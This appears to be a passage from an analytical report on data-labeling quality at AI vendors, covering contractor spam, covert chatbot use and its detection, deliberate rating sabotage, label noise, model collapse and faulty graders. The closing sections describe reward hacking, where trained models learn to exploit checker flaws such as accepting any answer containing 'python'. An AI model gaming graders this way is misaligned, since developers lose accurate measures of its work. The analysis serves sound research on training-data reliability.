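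| Nobody checked contributors' backgrounds or degrees | A former manager who reviewed their work |
| Scale once assigned 800 spammers to one team, and they spammed all of its tasks | The same former manager |
| Spammers often got paid, and some whom Scale caught came back by hiding their location | Former contractors |
| Scale had safeguards to detect and remove spam before delivery | A Scale spokesperson |

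The spokesperson also said that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies.

The documents are good evidence that spam reached Scale, because managers had no reason to invent it in instructions to their own staff. They are weaker evidence of how much spam there was, since a manager might write the same memo whether it made up 2 percent of the work or 40 percent. The figure of 800 is one person's recollection, and Landymore doesn't explain how the manager arrived at it.

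Reviewers would have struggled with a group that size. If 800 people each submitted five answers a day and a careful review of each answer took ten minutes, reviewing one day's answers would take 667 hours, or a full working day for 83 reviewers. The former manager said there weren't enough people to track the spammers down.

Excluding whole countries is a crude remedy for spam. If 200 of a country's 1,000 contributors submit spam, a ban also removes the 800 who don't. Some of the 200 will hide their location and come back, while honest workers are more likely to obey the ban, so spammers may make up a larger share of the people still working from that country than before. Spammers can also use other people's accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including accounts on Scale's platform Outlier.

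ZeroGPT may have caught careless copying, but detectors of that period often misclassified second-language speakers' writing as chatbot text. The former manager said that contributors often weren't native English speakers, so the tool may also have flagged contributors who wrote their own text.

### Did the spam reach Google?

Scale's reply doesn't contradict the documents. Contributors can submit a lot of spam while the customer receives little, provided the vendor catches enough of it. Suppose 20 of every 100 submissions are spam and the vendor delivers all 80 good ones. If it catches 18 of the 20, the customer gets 2 spam submissions out of 82, or 2.4 percent. If it catches only 10, the customer gets 10 out of 90, or 11 percent. Neither Scale's statement nor the workers' accounts include a catch rate.

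Google could settle the dispute if it still has the files. Specialists could check a random sample of 400 submissions from those months without knowing which workers Scale had suspected. They should find about 10 pieces of spam if the lower rate is right and about 44 if the higher one is. The count would be a minimum, because competent chatbot text is harder to recognise than gibberish and false statements.

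Scale could also publish its dated records of removed submissions, which would show whether it removed them before or after delivery. Google's records of the batches it sent back would help too. Payment records would not help, because a vendor may pay for a submission, later find that it is spam, and still remove it before delivery.

### Lists of suspected cheats

In the same month, Business Insider found that Scale had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI from Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the journalists reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents. Some were spreadsheets listing workers' private email addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks" and another "move all cheating taskers". Other files recorded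 pay disputes and named workers whom Scale had "mistakenly banned".

The lists support Scale's claim that it looked for cheats and confirm that it wrongly banned some people. They don't show how many, because Scale could list only the mistakes it had discovered. A worker who doesn't know what she is accused of will find it hard to prove a mistake. Reboot's *Training LLMs On My Loved Ones' Data* describes a data worker, R, who learned that his account no longer worked. A message mentioned a violation but said the company could not provide details.

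Strangers could have edited some of Scale's documents, not just read them, though Ticong mentions no case of anyone making edits. Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing its documents publicly.

### What buyers thought of the data

Meta bought 49 percent of Scale for $14.3 billion in June 2025. Reuters then reported that Google and Microsoft were backing away from the company, and OpenAI had been reducing its work with Scale for months, according to Ticong. Google's retreat is poor evidence that Scale's data was bad, because Google competes with Meta and had good reason not to show its training plans to a company that Meta partly owned.

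TechCrunch's *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI* cites several people who said that researchers at TBD Labs, a Meta group that trains new models, considered Scale's data low quality. The researchers preferred two of Scale's competitors, Surge and Mercor, even though Meta had a financial interest in Scale's success.

These sources were anonymous, however, and the report gives no error rates. The complaint may also have had little to do with spam. Scale began with a large, cheap workforce for simple labeling, but TechCrunch notes that newer models need data from doctors, lawyers and scientists, so researchers could find even an honest worker's answers too elementary to be useful.

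### OpenAI's outside contractors

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published two reports on the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real conversations between ChatGPT and its users. Each contractor picks an assignment from a dashboard, reads the conversation, summarises what the user wanted, and then rates and critiques several possible replies. Under the instructions, replies should be accurate, clear and suitably warm. The contractors also try to make ChatGPT less flattering and less likely to present itself as human.

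The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* adds that Mercor organises the work through a recruitment firm called Crossing Hurdles. Two companies therefore stand between OpenAI and the contractors. One contractor in North America earned more than $50 an hour.

Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using chatbots. Cox drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors, two of whom worked for Mercor.

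According to one document, some projects had more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three contractors said people had lost their work for using AI, and one claimed to see it "all the time". Another admitted using a chatbot and showed Cox what they described as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor told Cox they had needed "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job.

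Mercor replied that its contracts strictly forbid workers to use language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it removes experts from a project as soon as it confirms they used AI for a task. The statement supports the contractors' claim that people lose their jobs for this, but Mercor did not say how many. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

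### How reviewers judged suspected chatbot text

OpenAI's contractors worked under rules almost opposite to Scale's earlier advice to use ZeroGPT. A document for contractors who review others' work told them not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because detectors are unreliable. Reviewers also could not use AI, including Grammarly and machine translation. The contractors told Cox that reviewers look for repetitive words, very fast work, and punctuation typical of chatbots, such as too many dashes. The document told reviewers to consider "the overall pattern, not one clue".

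This rule is sensible if the clues are independent. Suppose there are three clues, each appearing in 10 percent of honest submissions and 60 percent of chatbot-written ones.

| Reviewer objects if she sees | Honest submissions flagged | Chatbot submissions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one clue | 27.1% | 93.6% |
| At least two clues | 2.8% | 64.8% |
| All three clues | 0.1% | 21.6% |

Requiring two clues instead of one cuts false alarms to about a tenth and still catches most chatbot text. But in practice the clues probably tend to occur together. A lawyer who writes formally may repeat stock phrases and use many dashes, so two clues in her work are hardly stronger evidence than one.

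It is also unclear how often the reviewers are right. Contractors post examples on Slack and ask each other whether AI wrote them, and one contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes. But people post the examples that look suspicious, and a colleague's opinion doesn't confirm who wrote them. A vendor could test its reviewers by adding texts of known origin to the work they review, including formal writing by honest contractors.

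The document also forbade reviewers from telling a contractor why they suspected her, because she could then hide the signs. But this leaves an honest contractor with no specific charge to answer. She might not realize that an early draft, or a colleague who watched her write, could help clear her.

### Ratings that were wrong on purpose

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies. The report doesn't link this person to OpenAI. The contractor sometimes chose replies at random without paying attention, and at other times deliberately chose the worst one to sabotage the training. Slashdot quotes the contractor as doubting that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating replies.

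Those other ratings help only if some of them cover the same replies. Suppose three people rate each pair of replies, and an honest rater picks the better one 80 percent of the time.

| Third rater | Majority picks the better reply |
|---|---|
| Honest | 89.6% |
| Chooses at random | 80.0% |
| Tries to choose the worse reply, and identifies it 80% of the time | 70.4% |

If nobody else rates the pair, the saboteur's choice goes into the data and is right only 20 percent of the time. Having several people rate each pair would limit the damage, but none of the reports gives the number of people who rated each reply.

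Gold questions with clear answers should expose this kind of sabotage quickly. A saboteur who always tried to choose the worse reply would average two right out of ten. Interviews and degree checks would be useless, because a well-qualified person can pick the worse reply more reliably than an unqualified one. But saboteurs could answer easy pairs correctly and choose the worse reply only on close ones, where a bad choice looks like a difference of taste.

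### From using chatbots to catching them

In June 2026, New Scientist interviewed several AI trainers who used chatbots against their employers' rules. HuffPost Greece gives a detailed account of the interviews, in which the trainers were given false names. One trainer, "Alice", said that every company she had worked for clearly prohibited chatbots and tried to catch people who used them, but she didn't think the companies could stop it. She told the chatbot to avoid its usual mannerisms, and thought only the most careless users got caught. She blamed low pay and short contracts that end without warning.

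"Carol" started more innocently, using a chatbot to check her work for guideline breaches because she was afraid of losing her income. After that, it became easier to pass everything through one. Many of her later projects involved inventing scenarios, so she had one model help with the scenario and another with the accompanying files. She said she felt somewhat guilty.

Her account matters because the product had changed. A rater who pastes in a chatbot's opinion spoils one judgment, but a scenario with its files may serve as a task that a model attempts thousands of times. Her story also shows why a ban on all AI use is hard to enforce. Using a chatbot to check a draft against the guidelines may well improve it, and a reviewer can't tell from the finished file whether the chatbot checked the draft or wrote it.

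"Bob" broke the rules while working for Outlier before the company promoted him to a job that included catching others. In Infrapink's forum thread about the article, another user quoted Bob as saying that managers went back and forth between "light tolerance" and "outright banning". Outlier used the program Hubstaff to take screenshots of workers' desktops at random moments, and Bob searched them for signs of AI. Some workers had left ChatGPT minimised or open in another tab, and others had desktop folders whose names gave them away.

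A former rule-breaker may be good at this job because he knows the tricks. He may also be lenient, or reluctant to report methods that he still uses. The interview doesn't show which was true of Bob. His promotion shows that Outlier's checks had missed his rule-breaking, or that his managers didn't mind it.

### Why each extra check could fail

**Interviews and entry tests** are the first thing a managed vendor adds. The Tynan Files, a journalist's newsletter, describes an Outlier advertisement that asked for a degree and mentioned a background check, a video interview and an exam. This differs greatly from the former manager's account of Scale's earlier program, though both may be accurate for different projects. The first-person essay *I Work in Hollywood* describes 20 unpaid hours of tests, plus an interview with an AI and a background check.

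Such screening can establish that an applicant is qualified, but not that she will do the work herself six weeks later or that she won't sell her account. Alice, Carol and Bob all worked for companies that had hired them knowingly, and their problem was not a lack of ability.

The threat of dismissal is also weak when jobs are short. *I Work in Hollywood* gives a first-hand account of a project that was meant to last two months at 20 hours a week but ended without notice after two weeks of 10 hours each. At $50 an hour, a contractor who expects the full project risks losing $8,000 by cheating on the first day, while one who expects only two 10-hour weeks risks $1,000. The risk of losing later projects adds to both figures, but a contractor who has seen several cancellations may not count on getting them.

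Reviewers are usually contractors too, with the same reasons to hurry as the labelers and access to the same chatbots. OpenAI's contractors had rules that forbade reviewers to use AI, which suggests that someone expected reviewers to use it. A hierarchy of reviewers keeps everyone honest only if a supervisor carefully checks the reviewers at the top. If the top reviewers also gain by approving work quickly, everyone below them has little reason to fear being caught.

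A second reviewer also catches fewer bad answers than expected when both reviewers look for the same clues. Suppose contractors submit 100 chatbot-written answers, 60 of them careless and 40 disguised in Alice's way, and each reviewer spots 90 percent of the careless ones but only 10 percent of the disguised ones. The first reviewer misses 42 answers, 36 of them disguised. The second misses about 33 of those 42, compared with about 18 if the second reviewer had missed the same overall proportion as the first.

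Fast growth makes good reviewers scarce. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes workers who told the Guardian that GlobalLogic, a vendor that rates answers for Google, went from 25 senior raters in 2023 to almost 2,000. Many of its raters were teachers, writers or people with doctorates. They had dozens of assignments a day and about ten minutes for each, which leaves even an expert little time to check a difficult claim.

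**Screen monitoring** can catch workers who use a chatbot on their work computer, but not those who use one on their phone. Suppose a program takes one screenshot at a random moment in every ten minutes, and a worker opens a chatbot for 30 seconds during each assignment. Each use has a 5 percent chance of appearing in a screenshot, so over 40 assignments the chance of at least one screenshot that shows the chatbot is 87 percent. Reviewers still have to find that screenshot. If each assignment takes half an hour, 40 assignments produce 120 screenshots per worker, or 1.2 million for a project with 10,000 workers.

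Monitoring can also penalise honest work. The newsletter Breaking Even This Week describes a worker who lost six hours' pay on a completed project because Hubstaff's screenshots had not captured enough keyboard activity, even though the job was mostly reading. Workers who know about such penalties have a reason to type more and read less, whatever the assignment requires.

The way vendors earn money works against all three checks. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a contractor on $50 an hour would bring in about $75. If the vendor discards an hour of work and pays someone to redo it, it loses $50, which is its margin on two good hours, and risks missing a deadline. A vendor that delivers bad work may lose the customer, but only if the customer notices. These incentives could explain why Bob's managers were sometimes tolerant, although he didn't give a reason.

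Contractors can earn less for time spent reading the guidelines than for labeling. AlgorithmWatch found Outlier advertisements that allowed lower pay during onboarding, when contractors learn a project's rules, and one allowed no pay at all.

### How common is it?

None of these reports shows what share of the work was bad. The contractor who told Cox that people lose their jobs "all the time" may be right even if cheating is rare. If 1 percent of the contractors on a 10,000-person project cheated and the vendor dismissed all 100 of them over a year, their colleagues would hear of about two cases a week. The vendor would dismiss the same number if half of the contractors cheated and it caught 2 percent of them.

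The people who speak to journalists are not a random sample either. Both Outlier workers who answered the Tynan Files said their contracts forbade them to discuss the job. Workers who left angrily or lost their accounts may be more willing to take that risk than satisfied ones. The Bulba documents cover one program, while the files Business Insider saw described at least ten projects for xAI alone, so Scale's other work may have been better or worse.

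The 1 percent rate of chatbot use that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific is not a good estimate for the large vendors, because vendors ask for long written answers, critiques and files, which give workers more reason to use a chatbot.

A vendor could estimate how often contractors on a project used chatbots by drawing a few hundred submissions at random and asking each contractor to explain the work on a video call soon after submitting it. Some who had used a chatbot would still explain the work well, so the estimate would be a minimum. The number of dismissals can't replace this check because it rises both when more people cheat and when reviewers get better at catching them.

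## How much does bad labeling harm the trained model?

The harm depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern. Random errors can fall on any item, so they partly cancel out, and more data can make up for them. But a model learns systematic errors, because the same kind of item is mislabeled in the same way each time.

### Random and shared mistakes

Suppose careful workers would call 70 percent of one chatbot's replies helpful and 60 percent of another's. If carelessness flips a fifth of the labels at random, the first figure becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62 percent, and the second becomes 56 percent. The difference between the chatbots shrinks from ten points to six.

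In general, flipping a fraction f of the labels shrinks the difference to 1 − 2f of its original size. The requester then needs roughly 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels, by the same inverse-square rule as for the weakened survey results of 2018.

| Labels flipped at random | Share of the difference that remains | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
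| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times as many |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times as many |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times as many |
| 50% | none | no number is enough |

Models can learn despite many random labeling errors. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labeled examples for every correctly labeled handwritten digit, and their model still recognised more than 90 percent of new digits. With ten possible digits, about 89 percent of all the labels were wrong, but the errors were spread evenly over nine digits, so the right label was still slightly more common than any other. Learning from such noisy labels required a much larger dataset. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that with enough data, some networks can overcome evenly spread errors if fewer than 90 percent of labels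 are wrong for ten categories, or fewer than 50 percent for yes-or-no questions.

Every worker in the bicycle batch labeled the 500 cargo tricycles as bicycles, so a model trained on those labels learns that tricycles are bicycles. A million more labels from the same workers would only reinforce the mistake, and if those workers also label the test photographs, the test will score it as correct. If the 500 errors had instead been spread at random across the 10,000 labels, about 475 of the tricycles would have the right label, and a model could learn to exclude them.

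### Errors in test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten well-known test sets of images, text and sound. They used trained models to flag labels that were probably wrong, then showed each flagged item to five Mechanical Turk workers. For the two largest sets, they showed workers only a sample of the flagged items. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

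By this measure, an average of at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15 percent for a set of handwritten digits, about 6 percent for the photographs in ImageNet, and about 10 percent for a collection of quick drawings. Experts then reviewed nearly 2,000 ImageNet photographs and also found problems with 16 percent of those the model had not flagged, which suggests that the total for ImageNet is closer to 20 percent. In most of the unflagged problem cases, the photograph fitted both of the labels on offer or neither, rather than simply having the wrong label.

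Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 image models largely unchanged. But on only the photographs whose labels had been corrected, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned the labelers' habits, including their mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues also suspected that developers had gradually chosen designs that scored well on the faulty labels.

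Mislabeled photographs with a clear correct label made up only 2.9 percent of the ImageNet test set. The researchers calculated that if that share rose to about 9 percent, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50. A company with a less carefully labeled test set could therefore choose the worse model. These models are now old, but later audits have found errors in benchmarks written by experts too.

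### Noise in preference data

Researchers measure the harm to chatbots by reversing a known share of the preferences in a dataset and training a model on the result. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) did this in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, using 19,852 comparisons and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely and the other less likely. A reward model then compared each trained model's replies with those of a model trained by DPO on the unaltered labels, so a win rate of 50 percent means the two were equally good.

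| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | DPO adjusted for the known error rate | Luo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | not tested | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

Their method gives less weight to labels that the partly trained model strongly contradicts. It and a rival method both recovered all the lost performance. But it flagged only about 30 percent of the reversed labels, and at most half of its flags were correct. A requester could use it to train a better model, but not to decide which workers to pay.

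Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on how reliably anyone can tell whether a single label has been reversed. If people prefer one reply to another by 70 to 30, and half the labels are reversed, someone who knew the 70–30 split would still be wrong 30 percent of the time about whether a particular label had been reversed.

Earlier results look less alarming. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. Reversing 40 percent of the labels lowered ordinary DPO's win rate only from 84.5 to 79.6 percent on one dataset and from 60.3 to 55.5 percent on the other. However, they compared the model's replies with fixed reference replies, which may be easier to beat than replies from a model trained on the unaltered labels.

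Nishimori and colleagues reduced the damage by changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. They chose a loss ℓ for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals the same constant K, where z measures how strongly the model agrees with the label. If a share f of labels is reversed at random, the average penalty becomes

(1 − f) × ℓ(z) + f × ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2f) × ℓ(z) + f × K

The errors shrink the penalty by the same factor as in the chatbot example and add a constant, so the same model still has the lowest penalty. On the second dataset, a model trained with one such loss had a win rate of 60.7 percent when 40 percent of the labels were reversed.

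Reward models also tolerate moderate random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting a quarter of the labels at random lowered a reward model's average accuracy on a standard test from 84.3 to 80.4 percent. Corrupting all of them reduced it to 53.2 percent, close to chance.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that error rates in public preference datasets range from slight to nearly 50 percent, and notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Some of that disagreement may be differences of taste rather than errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested standard methods on data where the chance of a reversed label depended on the content of the pair. The accuracy of all these methods fell sharply as reversals became more common.

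A simulation by Luo and colleagues shows why patterned errors are harder to correct. They measured how far the learned preferences deviated from the true ones. The average deviation was about 0.15 with correct labels, 0.38 when labels were reversed at random, and 0.59 when reversals depended on an irrelevant feature, which in real work might be the length of a reply. Adjusting for the overall error rate left the last figure at 0.59, and the best method reduced it only to 0.57. The simulation used a simple statistical model, so the figures may not carry over to chatbots.

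### Does chatbot-written data cause model collapse?

Undisclosed chatbot use also raises the worry of "model collapse", a decline in models that learn from earlier models' output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then had it continue each passage, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and had it produce another, and so on for nine generations.

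Later generations of the model became worse at predicting real articles when they trained on no original text, but the decline was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data.

Rare material disappears first. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 mentions a penny-farthing, and each generation of models trains on 10,000 sentences written by the one before. The chance that none of those sentences mentions a penny-farthing is about 37 percent. If that happens, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data will never mention one, and neither will its successors.

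In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that developers don't throw away their old data. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. The models got worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous data, but the error stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. For a model that generated faces, the error still rose slowly even when the old data was kept, and the faces lost details such as glasses. The original stories had also come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the story experiment doesn't test whether the original data has to be human.

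A simplified mathematical model explains the difference. If new data replaces old data, each generation adds one unit of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulates, generation i contributes only 1/i of the dataset and adds at most about 1/i² units:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this limit and stresses that the original data must remain in every round.

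*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) replied that mixing real and artificial data doesn't solve the problem. In its mathematical analysis, a model trained on a mixture generally remains worse than one trained on the same amount of real data, unless the artificial share shrinks towards zero. Both sides can be right, because those who defend mixing count only endlessly growing error as collapse, while *Strong Model Collapse* counts a lasting loss. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of "model collapse" in 28 papers. They consider a catastrophic decline unlikely under normal practice but expect models to lose some rare material. Schaeffer also co-wrote Gerstgrasser's paper defending keeping old data, so this verdict is not neutral.

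Larger experiments suggest that the type of artificial text matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no harm from one round of training on a mix of natural and model-rephrased text, but it did find signs of collapse from training on textbook-style text written by a model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still treats collapse as inevitable when models train only on artificial data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes continued use of human data as the standard remedy.

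A developer who follows this advice can still end up with too little human text if workers use chatbots without disclosing it. Suppose she wants human text to make up 10 percent of her training data and buys it from a vendor. If a chatbot wrote a third of that text, as in the 2023 summary experiments, the true share is 6.7 percent, and she doesn't know which texts to replace.

### What does a ban on chatbots protect?

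The argument for banning workers from using chatbots depends on the effects across many workers and on what the buyer is paying for. For a single worker, a ban can seem to protect bad work. If a chatbot labels photographs correctly 90 percent of the time and a hurried worker manages 80 percent, the worker improves the dataset by pasting in the chatbot's answers.

Five hurried workers who judge independently reach 94.2 percent accuracy by majority vote, while five who paste answers from the same chatbot stay at 90 percent. The chatbot's errors are also likely to fall on the same kinds of photographs, so a model trained on these labels will learn them. This matters most when people check a model's work, because a reviewer who consults the same model will tend to miss its errors.

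Written answers also become less varied when workers use chatbots. In Xu and Malkin's study, for example, suspected chatbot users often chose a scientist such as Turing as their dinner guest. Each answer was reasonable, but a model trained on thousands like them would learn little about whom people want to meet.

Buyers of labels often want information the model lacks, such as a nurse's knowledge of how her ward works or a reader's reaction to a joke. If a worker gets her answer from the model the developer is trying to improve, the answer mostly repeats what that model could already produce. Answers from a stronger model can still teach a weaker one, though *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that small models trained this way often fail on rare knowledge.

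Labelers who secretly use a chatbot are also being paid dishonestly. A developer who wants a chatbot's answers can generate them herself for far less than $50 an hour, and she will know which model and instructions produced them. Secret use hurts honest colleagues too, because they take longer and may look less productive.

None of these reasons requires a ban on all assistance. A worker who writes her own answer and has a chatbot correct the grammar still supplies the judgment and the facts. The results on rephrased text suggest that this may do little harm, although those experiments did not involve paid workers. For plain factual labels, a requester could openly use a chatbot and pay people to check the doubtful items. These workers might accept the chatbot's suggestions without checking them, as Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees described in the car industry. Asking workers to answer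 before they see the suggestion would keep their judgment independent, but it would save less time.

None of the collapse experiments compared workers who used chatbots with workers who didn't, so they don't show which group produces better labels. A requester could test this on her own task by letting a randomly chosen half of her workers use a chatbot, then comparing the two groups' accuracy on gold questions and how often workers within each group make the same mistake.

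## Why is a written grader harder to check than a label?

A label is one answer about one item, so a reviewer can check it by looking at that item. A grader is harder to check because it is a rule that has to judge every submission a model might produce, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. Its false accept rate is the share of wrong submissions it passes, and its false reject rate is the share of correct submissions it fails.

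### Both errors in one small task

Suppose a worker writes this task: "Write a program that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or reports an error if there isn't one." Program A sorts the list and takes the second number from the top. Program B removes repeated numbers first and then does the same.

| List | Right result | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
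| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9, 9, 7 | 7 | **9** | 7 |
| 5 | An error | An error | An error |

Program A is wrong, but it passes if the worker's tests contain only the first two lists, which is a false accept. Program B is right, but if the test for the last list requires the exact message "Need two distinct values", the program fails if it uses any other wording. This is a false reject, because the instructions never mention that message.

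Real tasks contain both faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test for seaborn, a Python charting library, that covered missing data only when both inputs had gaps, so it passed an incorrect patch (a change to the code). *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks taken from the software site GitHub. One task required a warning about an outdated feature but didn't specify the wording, while a hidden test required one particular sentence. All eight attempts in one batch added a warning. Two used the required sentence and passed, but four others failed only because their wording differed.

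Studies often report a different figure, the share of passing submissions that are wrong. This figure depends on how hard the task is. If a grader accepts 5 percent of wrong attempts and rejects 10 percent of right ones, about 5 percent of passes are wrong when half of all attempts are right. When only 5 percent of attempts are right, more than half of passes are wrong.

### Why the older checks work less well

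A requester can check a photograph's label by paying three people to label it and counting the matching answers. But three people writing tests for a program that finds the second-largest number in a list may choose entirely different lists, and all three sets of tests could be sound. For example, MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three original tests per problem and an extended set of about 105. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the two sets share no tests on 313 of 378 problems.

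To compare two graders, a buyer has to see how they score the same submissions. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) does this for rubrics by changing a response to meet or break one rubric's criterion, then checking whether its score on another rubric changes. Changes that made a response meet a criterion from a model-written rubric were irrelevant to the experts' rubric 82 to 87 percent of the time, and changes that made it break one were irrelevant 47 to 57 percent of the time. These figures show that the rubrics reward different things, but not which is better.

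For a grader, the gold questions are submissions whose correct verdicts are already known. Collections such as SWE-Gym typically use only two: the original code, which must fail, and the reference fix, which must pass. In the small task, the worker's own program would use her own error message, so this check would miss the unfair test. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) concludes that one correct solution is not enough to validate a set of tests, and uses eight per problem.

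Expert review helps judge what a grader contains. For *PRBench* (2025), a set of finance and law questions with rubrics, a second expert reviewed the criteria and judged 93.9 percent of them valid. But a reviewer who approves every criterion may still overlook one that is missing. In the small task, both of the worker's first tests are correct, so the reviewer herself has to think of testing a list with a repeated number.

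### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a buyer runs 300 of a model's submissions through a grader, has an expert check every one that passes, and finds no false accepts. As with the detection tool that raised no false alarms among 124 people, the true rate could still be above zero. False accepts could make up about 1 percent of all submissions, since a sample of 300 would then have a 5 percent chance of containing none. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 submissions. If most of them pass and the expert needs ten minutes for each, the check takes up to 500 hours.

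A 1 percent error rate would usually be very good for a batch of labels, but a grader with the same rate can be much worse for training, because the model's submissions change as it learns what passes. A sample used to check the grader includes only submissions the model produced before that change.

### How training makes a rare flaw common

Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's attempts is wrong in a particular way that the grader accepts. A sample of 300 attempts would miss this error 74 percent of the time. If the model then makes 6,400 attempts in training (100 rounds of 64), the chance that the error occurs at least once is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴⁰⁰, or 99.8 percent.

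A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its round:

A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

Here r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and A determines how much the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that attempt. If one attempt in 64 passes, its A is about 7.9, while each failed attempt gets about −0.13. If half pass, each passing attempt gets only 1. A lone pass on a hard task therefore has a large effect. If that pass is a false accept, the model will probably produce that kind of wrong submission more often in later rounds.

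*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of different errors by training small language models to add and subtract decimals. The researchers added faults to an otherwise perfect checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the accuracy figures for the two keyword faults; with a perfect checker, accuracy reached 85.6 percent.

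| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejected right answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepted answers close to the right one | Accuracy stopped improving early |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% |
| Accepted anything containing "python" | Accuracy fell to 0.6% |

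When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly. When the word was "python", the model began writing text that looked like code and then gave an arbitrary number. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the false accept rate started very low. False rejects did less harm because the model could learn to avoid the rejected format.

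Training on fixed labels doesn't multiply the errors in this way. A batch with 500 mislabeled tricycles still has 500, however many times a model trains on it. The difference is less clear for preference labels, because developers may use them to train a reward model that then acts as a grader.

A faulty grader does not always have such dramatic effects. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP problems, using either the original tests or the extended ones. The original tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, but after 400 steps the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points on new problems. False accepts did not become more common, and the model seems to have repeated its existing mistakes without learning to exploit the tests. About half of the submissions that only the original tests accepted were actually wrong, so some of the apparent leniency came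 from faults in the extended tests.

The different results may depend on how many tasks share a flaw. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, 12.8 percent of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the average fell to 2.5 percent when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, but rose to 16.0 percent when all 64 shared one. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on only a few problems, its rejections on the others teach the model to avoid that answer. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the shared case varied widely between runs and some training settings made wrong answers more common even when they weren't shared.

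If this finding holds for larger models, a flaw in a judging prompt that scores every task is more dangerous than a missing test in one task. The model also has more chances to hit a flaw that affects every task. In Zhang and colleagues' training runs, each of the 512 tasks received about 20 attempts. If a flaw is hit once in 1,000 attempts, the model would have about a 2 percent chance of hitting it in a single task, but would almost certainly hit it if it affected all 512.

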